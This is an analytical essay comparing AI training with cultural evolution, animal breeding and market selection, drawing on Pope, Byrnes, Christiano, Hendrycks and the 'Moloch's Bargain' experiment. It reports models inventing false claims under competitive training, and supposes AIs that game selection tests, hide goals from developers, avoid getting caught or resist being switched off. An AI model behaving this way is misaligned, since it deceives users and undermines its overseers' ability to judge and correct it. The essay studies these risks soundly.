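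Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody has given them anything new to read. Human brains have changed little in the past 100,000 years, yet in that time people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. Language models, by contrast, have improved because engineers kept giving them more parameters, more data and better training. A model that detects its own mistake can correct it later in the same conversation, but in January 2025, when Byrnes was writing, no public model could then revise its permanent knowledge as a person does.

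The jump Byrnes has in mind is an AI getting better by thinking, as the mathematicians do. This is neither of the routes that Pope allowed. An AI that designs a better AI is more like an early human breeding cleverer children. Byrnes's precedent is AlphaZero, a program that went from beginner to superhuman at chess in less than a day by playing against itself. An AI that could do this in every field would keep discovering options that its training never covered, as people did with ice cream and birth control. He expects its goals to surprise its makers, as ours would have surprised anyone who designed us.

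Pope answers that an AI can teach itself only as far as it can tell its good work from its bad work. Developers have the model produce many answers, train a new model on the ones a checker approves, and repeat. Suppose that 10% of a model's research plans are sound, 20% look sound but aren't, and 70% are obviously bad. A checker that can't tell the first two groups apart rejects only the 70%. After one round, a third of the plans are sound, and further rounds change nothing because the checker now approves everything. With a perfect checker, all of the plans would be sound. Chess has a perfect checker because the rules determine who won, and computer programs can check formal proofs, but no program can determine which of two military strategies is better.

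Byrnes replies that people built all of mathematics before such programs existed. Mathematicians develop a sense of which ideas are plausible, and this sense improves with practice. Pope accepts that an AI's judgement might improve along with its answers, so the two disagree about how far the improvement can go when nothing outside the AI corrects it. Culture gives some support to both views. People have made progress in law and economics without a perfect checker, but much less reliably than in chemistry, where a wrong theory soon produces a failed experiment.

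Even if AI learns to direct its own learning, the change could be gradual. A commenter under Pope's essay argued that the lack of self-directed learning is one inefficiency among many, that developers had neglected it mainly because ordinary text was cheaper, and that they would improve it bit by bit, like everything else. Byrnes asked him to compare two ways of spending a week planning an AI experiment: reading randomly chosen papers at exactly one second per word, or reading and thinking as one likes. The commenter agreed that a person would do far better with the second, but not that the AI systems of the time would. Byrnes himself would bet that the change will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

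Measured progress has so far been fast but mostly steady. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in September 2026 that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, had risen by about 14 points a year for two years. Individual tests can move much more suddenly, as when the best score on the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 puzzles went from under 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. This is what Pope would expect, but it doesn't refute Byrnes or Soares, who both predict that a change will come after a period without one. (Soares admits that this makes it hard for evidence to change a sceptic's mind in time, and says he doesn't find that convenient.)

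### Customs that spread at their carriers' expense

Culture also matters to the argument about AI because of what it favours. Genes mostly pass from parents to children, so a gene that makes people have fewer children usually dies out. Customs also pass between friends, from teachers to pupils and from famous people to strangers, so a custom can spread even if the people who follow it have fewer children. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed this with a mathematical theory in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985).

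Suppose that in a stable population, where each adult leaves one child on average, people who follow a certain custom leave only 0.5 children who also follow it. Each follower also persuades 0.7 other people to take it up. A thousand followers then become 500 + 700 = 1,200 in the next generation. The custom grows by 20% per generation and has about 6,200 followers after ten generations. A gene with the same effect on births would go from a thousand carriers to about one over the same period, because carriers can pass it only to their children.

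Monks are an extreme case because they have no children. Each has to recruit one successor on average, and monasteries have managed this for well over a thousand years. But a custom that leaves its followers with fewer children depends on other people's children for recruits. As followers run out of people to persuade, each recruits fewer, and once the average falls below 0.5, the custom in the example starts to shrink. If everyone followed it, the population would halve every generation.

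Boyd and Richerson suggested that small families in rich countries may have spread in a similar way. People who put off having children have more time to train as teachers, managers or officials, and these jobs give them more influence on what others think and want. Their pupils and juniors pick up their ambitions, and with them the habit of having children late. In Kaplan's account, by contrast, people evolved to strive for status and now limit their families to get it. The Uppsala registers fit both accounts, since they recorded how many descendants people had but not whom they imitated. Both could be true, because people are more likely to copy the successful if they want success themselves.

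Boyd and Richerson argue that natural selection left us open to customs that reduce the number of our descendants because copying other people is useful on the whole, even if some of what we copy is bad for us. Henrich's best-known example shows how useful copying can be.

People in much of the Amazon eat bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape and grate the roots, wash the pulp to separate it into fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the rest for two days before baking it. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness. But the remaining cyanide would cause harm over years, so a cook who skipped the other steps to save work would probably never connect the shortcut with her family's poor health. In the sixteenth century the Portuguese took manioc to Africa without the Amazonian way of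 preparing it, and people in parts of Africa still suffer from chronic cyanide poisoning.

The method could develop without anyone understanding cyanide. Households with a safer recipe were healthier, and their neighbours copied the whole recipe because they couldn't tell which parts mattered. Copying without knowing why also lets harmful customs spread. A girl may be told that it has always been so, whether she asks why the pulp has to stand for two days or why she has to enter a convent. A commenter on Pope's essay contrasted food rules like these with science, in which at least some people have to understand what they are doing. A chemist can measure the cyanide after each step and find out which steps are needed.

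### What culture selects for

A custom lasts if enough people learn it, stick to it and pass it on. In the Price equation, w would be the number of people who learn a custom from each follower, whether or not they are the follower's children. By that measure, the manioc recipe and monastic vows have both done well. Two other possible objectives of culture, helping people have descendants and making them healthy and happy, don't determine which customs last. The recipe succeeds at both, while the vows fail at the first and are hard to judge by the second.

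Both customs show that copying can favour things that are bad for whoever does the copying. Neither is a case of inner misalignment, because a recipe has no goals. Monks also don't show that culture failed to give people its own goal, since nobody supposes that monks should want to maximise the number of monks. AI systems are vulnerable to the same problem when they learn from each other's output. Pope himself thinks that AI refining its own training data is the riskier of his two routes, because the feedback could move models away from human values. He also finds the long-term effects of training models on the output of earlier ones hard to predict.

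Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's answers contain a confident but unfounded prediction, and that people repost those answers twice as often as the others. If the next chatbot learns from the reposted text, about 2% of its answers will contain such a prediction. After seven rounds, more than half will, even though no developer rewarded the habit and no user benefits from it. But developers choose their training data and can remove the predictions if they notice them, whereas nobody chooses what culture as a whole passes on. The comparison is therefore a reason to check what models pass on to their successors, but it doesn't show that the checks will fail.

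As with the manioc recipe, a trained model may behave well because of details of its training that its developers do not understand, and a developer who removes one that looks useless may not see the harm for a long time. Unlike the Tukanoan cooks, who could only trust their grandmothers, AI developers can train the model with and without the detail and compare the results. The comparison helps only if they measure the right thing for long enough, since a cook who skipped a step and checked her family for only a week would have found nothing wrong.

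## Selective breeding of animals

In selective breeding, unlike in cultural evolution, one person can control the selection. A dairy farmer chooses which cows will have calves based on the trait she wants, decides how to feed and house them, and can change her plans if the calves disappoint her. AI developers similarly choose both the reward and the situations in which a model can earn it. Several critics of the argument from human evolution therefore think breeding is the better comparison.

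### Breeding for friendliness

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky. He calls natural selection a fairly weak analogy for training, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. He says breeding would be a better analogy and seems to support "a different and much more tentative conclusion".

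He imagines a programme that breeds humans to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to let others correct them. He thinks the people it produced would quite likely be both across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the programme carefully at every stage, he thinks it would plausibly break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities. He still thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and he opens the same list with that view.

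*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* objects that people in such a programme might learn to game whatever measure of friendliness the breeders used. It also points out that the breeders could start from friendly humans, who already exist, whereas nobody has yet seen an aligned superhuman AI.

A forum essay from January 2026 compares AI training to the breeding of dogs. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of cortisol, a stress hormone. They also release a lot of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they see human faces. The essay says we should judge dogs by how well they suit people, not by how many puppies they could have had, and that by this standard they turned out rather well. It predicts that gradient descent will do better still, because a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation or a lucky litter, while gradient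 descent adjusts every parameter directly. But the essay says a superintelligent dog would probably not be safe, because it might replace us with owners who loved it and played with it more than any human does.

Dogs are a favourable example of selective breeding. Jared Diamond, who writes about the history of farming, counted 148 species of large plant-eating land mammals, of which people had domesticated only 14 before the twentieth century. Nobody made a long attempt with most of the others, so this isn't a success rate. Breeders also seem to have controlled dogs' temperament less closely than their looks. Kathleen Morrill and colleagues surveyed the owners of more than 18,000 dogs and reported in 2022 that breed accounted for only about 9% of the differences in behaviour between individuals.

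### What breeders can predict

Breeders have a simple equation for how fast a trait will change:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, or how much the chosen parents exceed their generation's average. R is the response, or how much their offspring exceed that average. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from the added-up effects of genes. Suppose a herd gives 6,000 kilos of milk per cow each year, and the farmer breeds only from cows that average 7,000 and bulls of equal merit. Then S is 1,000. If h² is 0.3, R is 0.3 × 1,000, or 300, and the daughters will average 6,300 kilos. The other 700 kilos of their parents' advantage came from things like good grazing and luck, which calves don't inherit.

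If all the cows were equally good, the selection differential (S) would be zero and nothing would change. Breeding therefore needs some animals that already have more of the desired trait than others, which is why it matters that some humans are friendly to begin with.

Selection for one trait usually moves others too. One gene may affect both, or two genes may lie so close together that calves tend to inherit them as a pair. If the farmer selects for trait X, the change in trait Y is

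CR = i × h(X) × h(Y) × r × σ(Y)

Here i is the selection differential for X in standard deviations, each h is the square root of that trait's heritability, and σ(Y) is the standard deviation of Y. The genetic correlation r, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how much the same inherited differences affect both traits.

Let Y be the number of days a cow takes to become pregnant again after calving. Suppose it has a heritability of 0.04, a standard deviation of 50 days and a genetic correlation of 0.4 with milk yield. If milk yields have a standard deviation of 1,000 kilos, i is 1. Y then increases by 1 × 0.55 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 50, or about 2.2 days, per generation. The farmer would not notice this in a herd where cows often differ by 50 days, but after ten generations the increase is about three weeks.

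Something similar happened to real dairy cattle, which breeders selected heavily for milk yield in the second half of the twentieth century. Royal and colleagues compared British records from two periods and found that the proportion of cows that conceived at the first attempt fell from about 56% around 1980 to 40% in the late 1990s. Changes in feeding and herd management caused some of the fall, but high milk yield is genetically correlated with poor fertility, so selection probably caused some of it too. Breeders eventually added fertility to the scores they use to rank bulls. American breeders did so in 2003, and the genetic decline in fertility there has since stopped.

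This is a fairly hopeful precedent, because breeders could correct the side effect once they started to measure it. But it took them decades, and some side effects are harder to separate from the trait people wanted. Pugs, for example, have trouble breathing because of the flat faces that breeders selected for. Trained models also change in ways that nobody rewarded, and AI developers are less able than cattle breeders to predict these changes. A breeder can estimate genetic correlations from family records before starting, but nobody has a table of which behaviours in a neural network will change together.

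### The Siberian foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began to breed silver foxes for tameness alone. He wanted to know whether other features of domestic animals, such as patchy coats, would follow. He started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Experimenters tested the pups every month by offering them food and trying to stroke them. They let no more than about 5% of the males and 20% of the females breed. They didn't train the foxes and kept contact brief, so any tameness would come from genes rather than practice.

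Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev's death, described the results in 1999. By the sixth generation, her team had to add a new top category for pups that whimpered for attention and licked people's hands. This category included 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70–80% by the late 1990s. After about 30 generations, the foxes had roughly a quarter as much stress hormone in their blood as foxes in a control group.

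These foxes are a partial answer to the objection that friendly humans already exist. The team started with foxes that were slightly less frightened than the rest and bred foxes that behaved in ways its original categories didn't cover. So breeders can go beyond the best animal they start with, but they need a path of small improvements, and someone has to be able to tell at each step which animals are better.

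The foxes became famous mostly for changes that nobody had selected for, such as the white patches, curly tails and floppy ears that appeared in some of them. Textbooks presented these as by-products of selection for tameness. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed this. The founders' ancestors came from fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century, and photographs from those farms show tame foxes and white patches decades before Belyaev began. Such features may have become more common by chance in a small breeding population.

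Trut's figures suggest that popular accounts exaggerated the changes in the foxes' appearance. A white star on the head was about 17 times as common among the tame foxes as among ordinary farm foxes, but floppy ears were rare in both groups, occurring in 230 per 100,000 tame foxes and 170 per 100,000 farm foxes. The evidence that selection for tameness also changed the foxes' ears is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it changed their stress hormones.

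The criticism weakens the result about tameness less, because ordinary farm foxes had much the same ancestors and mostly stayed afraid of people. But the experiment should get less credit for turning a wild animal into a pet, because fur farmers had spent more than half a century on the first part of that process before Belyaev's team began its forty years of work. Trut had already acknowledged that the founders were tamer than wild foxes.

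### The hens that killed each other

Egg farmers often keep several hens in one cage, where a hen can get more food by pecking the others away from it. Suppose that in a peaceful cage of nine, each hen lays 250 eggs a year. In another cage of nine, one bully lays 270, but the other eight lay only 230 each. A breeder who selects the hen that lays the most eggs will pick the bully, while one who compares whole cages will breed from the peaceful hens, because their cage produces 2,250 eggs and the bully's produces 2,110.

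William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, housed hens from the same family together, left their beaks untrimmed, and selected whole cages for breeding according to how many eggs the hens laid and how long they lived. In results he published in 1996, the annual death rate fell from 68% in the second generation to 9% in the fourth. Annual egg production rose from 91 eggs per hen to 237.

Muir and James Craig also compared these hens with an unselected line and with a commercial line, whose breeders had selected mainly for the output of individual birds. In cages of twelve, again with untrimmed beaks, 20% of Muir's hens died, against 54% of the unselected hens and 89% of the commercial ones. Selecting cages had apparently made hens less violent, while selecting individuals had the opposite effect. But the commercial hens had different ancestors, so we can't tell from this comparison how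 much of their violence came from the method of selection.

In a cleaner later experiment, Muir bred two lines of Japanese quail for body weight over 23 rounds of selection. In the first line he considered only how a bird's genes affected its own weight, and in the second he also counted their effect on the birds around it. The first line gained no weight and its death rate rose, while the second got heavier with no rise in its death rate.

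The commercial breeders counted the eggs correctly, but a bullying hen's score didn't include the harm she did to her cage-mates. A company could make the same mistake with AI agents that share a pool of computers. If it rates each agent by the number of tasks completed, it may reward an agent for taking computing time that the others needed.

### Whether AI systems face blind selection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition will make AI development closely resemble natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. AI systems meet all three because there are many of them, developers adapt new ones from old ones, and companies copy those that do well. Natural selection tends to favour selfish creatures,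 so Hendrycks expects the most influential AI systems to be selfish.

For example, one firm might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will sometimes make more money, so other firms will copy it.

In an appendix, Hendrycks explains why he doesn't treat people's choices about which systems to copy as a separate kind of selection. He argues that in practice companies choose whatever keeps them competitive, which may not be what they would ideally want. If one company selects against selfishness, another can build a more selfish system that does better. It may also be too late to select against a trait once people depend on the systems that have it.

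In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions can be met regardless of who or what does the selecting, so spaniel breeding meets them too. But the selfishness of wild animals comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Breeders have long killed dogs that attacked people, or refused to breed from them, and most dogs are docile as a result.

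Boudry and Friederich use biologists' usual test for domestication, which is whether people control an animal's reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates and so are only partly domesticated. AI systems pass the test so far, since GPT-4 did not compete in the wild and produce GPT-5 by copying itself with slight variations. Passing the test doesn't make them safe, because an army could have complete control over its drones' reproduction and keep only the deadliest.

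The two philosophers also think developers can select models deliberately without understanding how the models work. Farmers bred crops and animals for thousands of years without knowing what genes were. They had some nasty surprises, such as potatoes that turned out poisonous, but they were still choosing which plants and animals to breed.

The two sides agree about what would happen if people lost control. Boudry and Friederich expect that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time, selection would favour those that resisted being switched off. They call this "going feral". In a shorter essay, also titled *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) says the argument made him take evolutionary scenarios more seriously. He also admits that domestication is never complete. After thousands of years of breeding, dogs still bite, and cattle and sheep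 still struggle against slaughter. AI systems can't inherit such instincts from wild ancestors, but language models learn from text written by people, who want to stay alive.

The disagreement is partly about the word "selfish". Hendrycks applies it to anything that helps an AI's information spread with little regard for people. One of his examples is an AI so charming that its users would be outraged if anyone deleted it. Boudry and Friederich point out that in this sense a spaniel's genes selfishly manipulate breeders with floppy ears and fluffy fur. Companies may well produce AI systems that are selfish in this sense, but that alone is no reason to expect the systems to seize power.

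Boudry and Friederich are right on the main point, that Lewontin's conditions don't imply ruthlessness. But Muir's comparison shows why controlling reproduction isn't enough to prevent it. People chose the parents of every commercial hen and still got birds that pecked each other to death. Selectors select only for what they measure and can miss everything else. Companies will measure profit carefully, so much depends on whether customers, courts and regulators make harmful behaviour unprofitable.

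### Animals that could not study for the test

Belyaev had to select foxes by how they scored when a person reached towards them, so friendliness rose only as far as it was genetically correlated with the score. Suppose the score and friendliness each have a heritability of 0.25, and the selection intensity, i, is 1. The score then rises by 0.25 standard deviations per generation. By the formula for a correlated response, friendliness rises by 0.25 times r, the genetic correlation between the two. That is 0.225 standard deviations if r is 0.9 but only 0.025 if r is 0.1, and the breeder sees the same improvement in the scores in both cases.

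A test can go wrong like this even if the animal doesn't know what the test is for. In the 1920s and 1930s the psychologist Robert Tryon bred one line of rats that made few mistakes in a maze ("maze-bright") and another that made many ("maze-dull"). When Lloyd Searle gave both lines other tests in 1949, the bright rats were not generally better learners. They seem to have been keener on food, and the dull rats more afraid of the moving parts of Tryon's maze.

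Tryon's rats were not trying to mislead him, but an AI system that understood how its developers selected models could behave well in order to be selected, and r might then fall as the system became more capable. Hendrycks gives this as a reason why selecting against selfishness may fail. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish AI would try to undermine its own domestication, but they call the argument nearly circular, because the AI would have to be selfish already. That is a fair reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness, but it is less reassuring about AI in general, because a system could become selfish in some other way. It could also have a reason to hide any goal that its developers would want to remove, including one it had picked up by accident, like the agent that learned to go to red things. Boudry and Friederich set this possibility aside because it wouldn't be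 a case of natural selection.

Breeders have also always been cleverer than their animals. Nobody knows what would happen in a breeding programme if the animals began to outwit the breeders, so Christiano's example becomes speculative at that point. He proposes that the smartest friendly people run the programme, so that each generation selects a next one only slightly more able than itself. The equivalent in AI would be to test new models with slightly less capable ones that developers already trust.

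That would help keep the testers from falling far behind, but small errors could add up. If each generation had a 99% chance of choosing a trustworthy successor, the chance of fifty good choices in a row would be about 61%. Breeders can do better if they notice a mistake and go back to an earlier generation. Christiano's forecast therefore depends on whether the testers would notice their mistakes, which we can't learn from breeding dogs and foxes.

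Belyaev and Trut also had a lot of room for mistakes. They bred about 45,000 foxes in forty years and rejected most of them. AI companies train far fewer leading models, although gradient descent partly makes up for this by correcting each one many times during training. Misjudging a model can also do more harm than misjudging a fox. If an experimenter misjudged a fox, someone might get bitten, and the team could leave that fox out of the next breeding season. Millions of people may already be using a model before anyone finds out that the company misjudged it.

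## Firms under market competition

In a market, firms that keep losing money close, and profitable firms can expand. Unlike in breeding, nobody chooses which ones survive. Many economists have concluded that the firms that survive competition behave as if they maximised profit, whatever their managers intend. If they are right, a market is an optimisation process that produces the behaviour it selects for, even when the people involved have other goals.

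### Survivors who never aimed at profit

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers driving out of Chicago on roads they had picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might admire their drivers' foresight. If the stations then move to another road, the drivers stranded there can start again while the others run out of petrol, so the traffic shifts even though no driver has changed route. Alchian argued that markets can work in the same way, because a firm that makes a profit survives whether its managers sought the profit or made it by luck.

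A lucky firm can look skilful for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if their heirs carry on the game, about a dozen are still playing after a thousand years. So we can learn little about a firm's managers from its surviving a hundred years unless we know how many firms started out with it.

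An economist can still make predictions about such a market. Suppose every employer says he ignores wages when deciding how many people to employ. If wages rise, firms that happen to use fewer workers per machine will have lower costs and be more likely to survive. The industry will then use fewer workers per machine, even if no employer decided to.

Friedman (1953) went further than Alchian, arguing that economists can treat firms as if they maximised profit because firms that behave otherwise tend to lose resources. He thought asking businessmen how they make decisions was about as useful as asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. Alchian had claimed only that survivors make some profit and do better than their actual competitors, so if all the bakers in a town are bad, the least bad one prospers. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) notes that both evolutionary economists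 and defenders of profit maximisation admire Alchian's paper, but his paper doesn't support the idea that survivors are close to the best possible.

Training, like a market, responds to results. An answer earns the same reward whether the model gave it to get the reward, to help the user or out of habit. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model aims at high scores, just as a profitable bakery doesn't show that the baker cares about money rather than bread. To find out what she cares about, we would have to see what she does when good bread is no longer profitable. Similarly, to find out what a model aims at, we would have to test it in situations where the possible aims lead to different answers.

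### The firm that reinvests

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, used simple models of an industry to criticise Friedman's argument. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that Friedman's conclusion depended on several unstated assumptions. According to Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, Winter also tried to work out when competition would select maximisers.

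Competition can favour firms that grow faster over firms that are more profitable, because firms differ in how much of their profit they reinvest. Friedman wrote that successful firms "acquire resources with which to expand", but their owners may prefer to spend the money. Suppose firms A and B each start with £1 million of capital. A earns 10% a year and reinvests 40% of that, so it grows by 4% a year. B earns only 7% but reinvests 90% of it, so it grows by 6.3%. After 50 years A has £7.1 million and B has £21.2 million. The average return on capital across the two firms has fallen from 8.5% to about 7.8%, because most of the capital is now in the less profitable firm.

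Whether competition has picked the maximiser depends on whether we count the rate of profit, the total or the dividends, just as the verdict on natural selection depends on the measure of fitness. A defender of Friedman could call B the maximiser because its total profit overtakes A's after 17 years, but A pays its owners more than B does every year for almost a century. We also can't say that whichever firm grew must have been maximising, because that would make Friedman's claim true by definition.

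Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, prove a more general result. In their basic model each owner has one firm and can't borrow. Every year he divides the firm's revenue between his own spending and next year's inputs. His fate depends on

β × R

where R is the revenue from an extra pound put into the firm and β is his discount factor, the weight he gives to next year's enjoyment compared with this year's. If one owner's βR stays above another's by a steady margin, the other's share of the industry's capital shrinks towards zero.

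The two firms above fit this model if each owner's enjoyment rises with the logarithm of his spending, because he then reinvests a fraction β of his revenue. Firm A turns £1.00 into £1.10 and reinvests £1.04, so its owner's β is 1.04/1.10, or about 0.945. Firm B turns £1.00 into £1.07 and reinvests £1.063, so its owner's β is about 0.993. B outgrows A because its owner is more patient and so reinvests a larger share of revenue.

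If the owners are equally patient, firms that maximise profit drive out firms whose returns are consistently lower, but the market may still not settle into a stable state. As some firms grow, prices change, and this changes which firms are most profitable. Blume and Easley construct examples in which the industry cycles endlessly, and one in which the economy produces less than it could. These examples support the economist Tjalling Koopmans's objection that if selection is our reason for believing in profit maximisation, economists should model selection itself.

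Risk makes it harder for profit-maximising firms to survive. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) studies owners who want the greatest expected value of dividends, counting later dividends for less. Such owners never leave more than a certain amount in the firm, so it eventually fails. Suppose the limit is £10 million and the firm has a one-in-four chance of losing £1 million in any month. Ten bad months in a row will ruin it. The chance of this in any given ten months is about one in a million, but it is bound to happen if the firm continues indefinitely. Firms whose owners follow other policies, such as letting reserves build up, may survive for ever, although their dividends are worth less to the owners.

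### Which traders survive

Friedman's argument seems to fit financial markets better, because an investor with wrong beliefs can lose money to one with correct beliefs within days. *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) shows that the argument holds in complete markets, where people can bet on every possible outcome, if everyone is equally patient.

Suppose Ann and Ben each bet all their money every year on whether the summer will be wet, and the true chance is 50%. Ann believes the chance is 50%, so she puts half her money on wet and half on dry. Ben believes it is 60%, so he puts 60% on wet and 40% on dry. A wet summer multiplies Ben's wealth relative to Ann's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a dry one multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. One of each multiplies it by 0.96, so if they started with equal wealth, Ben has only 13% as much as Ann after 50 wet and 50 dry summers.

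Now suppose that Ann also spends 5% of her wealth each year while Ben spends 2%. His relative wealth gets an extra factor of 0.98/0.95 each year, so after the same hundred summers he is 2.9 times as rich as she is. In general, the trader who survives is the one with the highest value of

ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the true probability of each outcome, q is the probability the trader gives it, and the sum is zero for someone whose beliefs are correct. The score is −0.051 for Ann and −0.041 for Ben. Patience can therefore make up for error, just as reinvestment made up for firm B's low profits.

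The result also requires the economy's total resources to stay within fixed limits. A trader's attitude to risk then doesn't affect survival. In incomplete markets, where people can't trade every risk, it can affect survival, and traders with accurate beliefs may lose out. Blume and Easley's 2002 paper has examples of irrational investors who grow richer and keep funding firms that don't maximise profit.

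De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991). They studied investors who misjudge how risky shares are, and assumed that these investors' trades don't affect prices. These investors can earn more on average than equally cautious investors who judge the risk correctly, and can end up with most of the wealth.

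An invented example shows why. Suppose cash pays nothing, and shares return 6% a year on average with a standard deviation of 20%. If an investor keeps a fraction w of her wealth in shares, her wealth grows in the long run by roughly 0.06w − 0.02w² a year. A cautious investor who knows the risk holds half her wealth in shares and grows by 2.5%. An equally cautious one who thinks the variance is half its true size holds everything in shares and grows by 4%. After 50 years he will typically be about twice as rich. (Too much confidence is harmful, since someone who borrows to hold three times his wealth in shares doesn't grow at all.)

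The cautious investor made no mistake in giving up some growth for safety, because she values safety even though the market doesn't reward it. A bank that tested a thousand AI trading agents and kept the ones with the most money after a few years could likewise end up with agents that underestimate risk.

### Profitable factories and productive ones

Evidence from real firms also shows a gap between what competition rewards and what people hope it will reward. Economists have often found that productive factories are more likely to survive, but most measured productivity by the value of what a factory sold, so a factory that charged high prices looked efficient.

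Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson separated the two in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008). They used the US manufacturing censuses from 1977 to 1997 and chose eleven products uniform enough to measure output by quantity, among them ready-mixed concrete, block ice and roasted coffee. This gave them nearly 18,000 observations of individual plants.

Suppose two concrete plants each spend £8,000 a week. One makes 100 loads and sells them at £90, for a profit of £1,000. The other makes 90 loads but is close to several building sites, so it can charge £110 and earns a profit of £1,900. The second plant is less productive but more profitable, so it is more likely to stay open.

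In the census data, plants that produced more from the same inputs tended to charge less, with a correlation of about −0.54. Physical productivity and strong demand both helped a plant survive, but demand had the larger effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in demand for a plant's product cut its chance of closing before the next census, five years later, by about five percentage points, while the same increase in physical productivity cut it by about one.

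Competition did favour efficient plants, but it selected for profit, which also depends on other things. In AI training, the literal reward corresponds to profit, and what the developers intend corresponds to efficiency. A chatbot whose users rate its answers can raise its score by being right more often or by sounding more pleasant. How much it learns of each depends on how much each raises the ratings and how easy each is to learn.

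### Language models that compete for customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, put language models under something like market pressure. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and three tasks: selling products, winning votes for political candidates and getting attention for news on social media. For the sales task, a model read an Amazon product description and wrote two sales pitches. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 customers with different life stories, each of whom chose between the pitches.

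El and Zou trained the model to increase the probability of the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. They trained on 1,024 product descriptions and tested on 1,024 others. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or misleading claims. The other tasks used candidates' biographies and news articles instead of product descriptions.

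After training with text feedback, each model competed against its untrained version. The table shows how often the trained version won and what share of its messages the checker flagged for misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other tasks).

| Task | Model | Contests won | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
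| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

(The paper's abstract isn't a safe guide here, because for sales and elections it pairs gains with harms from a different model or training method.)

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Nobody rewarded the models for inventing things, but the simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they didn't penalize inventions that sounded good. Bullying hens did well under egg breeders for a similar reason, because the breeders'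 selection didn't penalize bullying.

Several of the effects are small, though. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 26 in a thousand. Qwen's rose from 9 to 13, but its pitches hardly sold any better, so the extra deception can't have been a side effect of much greater success. On social media, Llama won more contests while making fewer false claims. The margins of error that El and Zou report come from running the checker three times, so they don't measure how much the results would change if someone trained the models again.

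The results also depended on the imagined audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by facts such as age, education and income. On average, misrepresentation in sales again increased, by 18%, as did populist rhetoric in elections, by 19%. Disinformation in elections didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

To test whether the gains carried over to people, El and Zou had human participants compare product descriptions from Llama before and after training. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, almost the same rate as the simulated customers. This is good evidence that the simulation captured what makes a description attractive. The comparisons didn't cover what happens after a sale, when a buyer finds that her silicone case is hard plastic, returns it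 and leaves a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims and so reduce the problem. They also point out that people may eventually let AI assistants shop for them, in which case a simulated customer would be quite close to the real one.

Experiments like this one resemble ordinary training more than a market, because no seller goes bankrupt and no rival enters. But they directly test what happens to a language model when its score depends on winning customers, which we can't learn from the history of real firms.

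### Copying, time and planning

In Alchian's comparison with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Firms are poor at imitation. A rival can copy a café's menu, but the café may do well because its rent is low or customers like the owner, and the owner may not know the reason herself. Alchian saw that a bad copy is occasionally better than the original, so firms also innovate by accident. Each step of gradient descent starts from exactly the parameters that the last one left, so it doesn't depend on lucky copying to preserve what works.

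Markets also have little time to select among firms. Suppose firms like B start with 1% of an industry's capital and firms like A have the rest. At the growth rates above, the B firms would need about 210 years to reach half. Few industries stay the same for that long, and a change in technology or fashion may favour different firms. A large training run, by contrast, has many thousands of steps, all optimising the same measure unless the developers change it.

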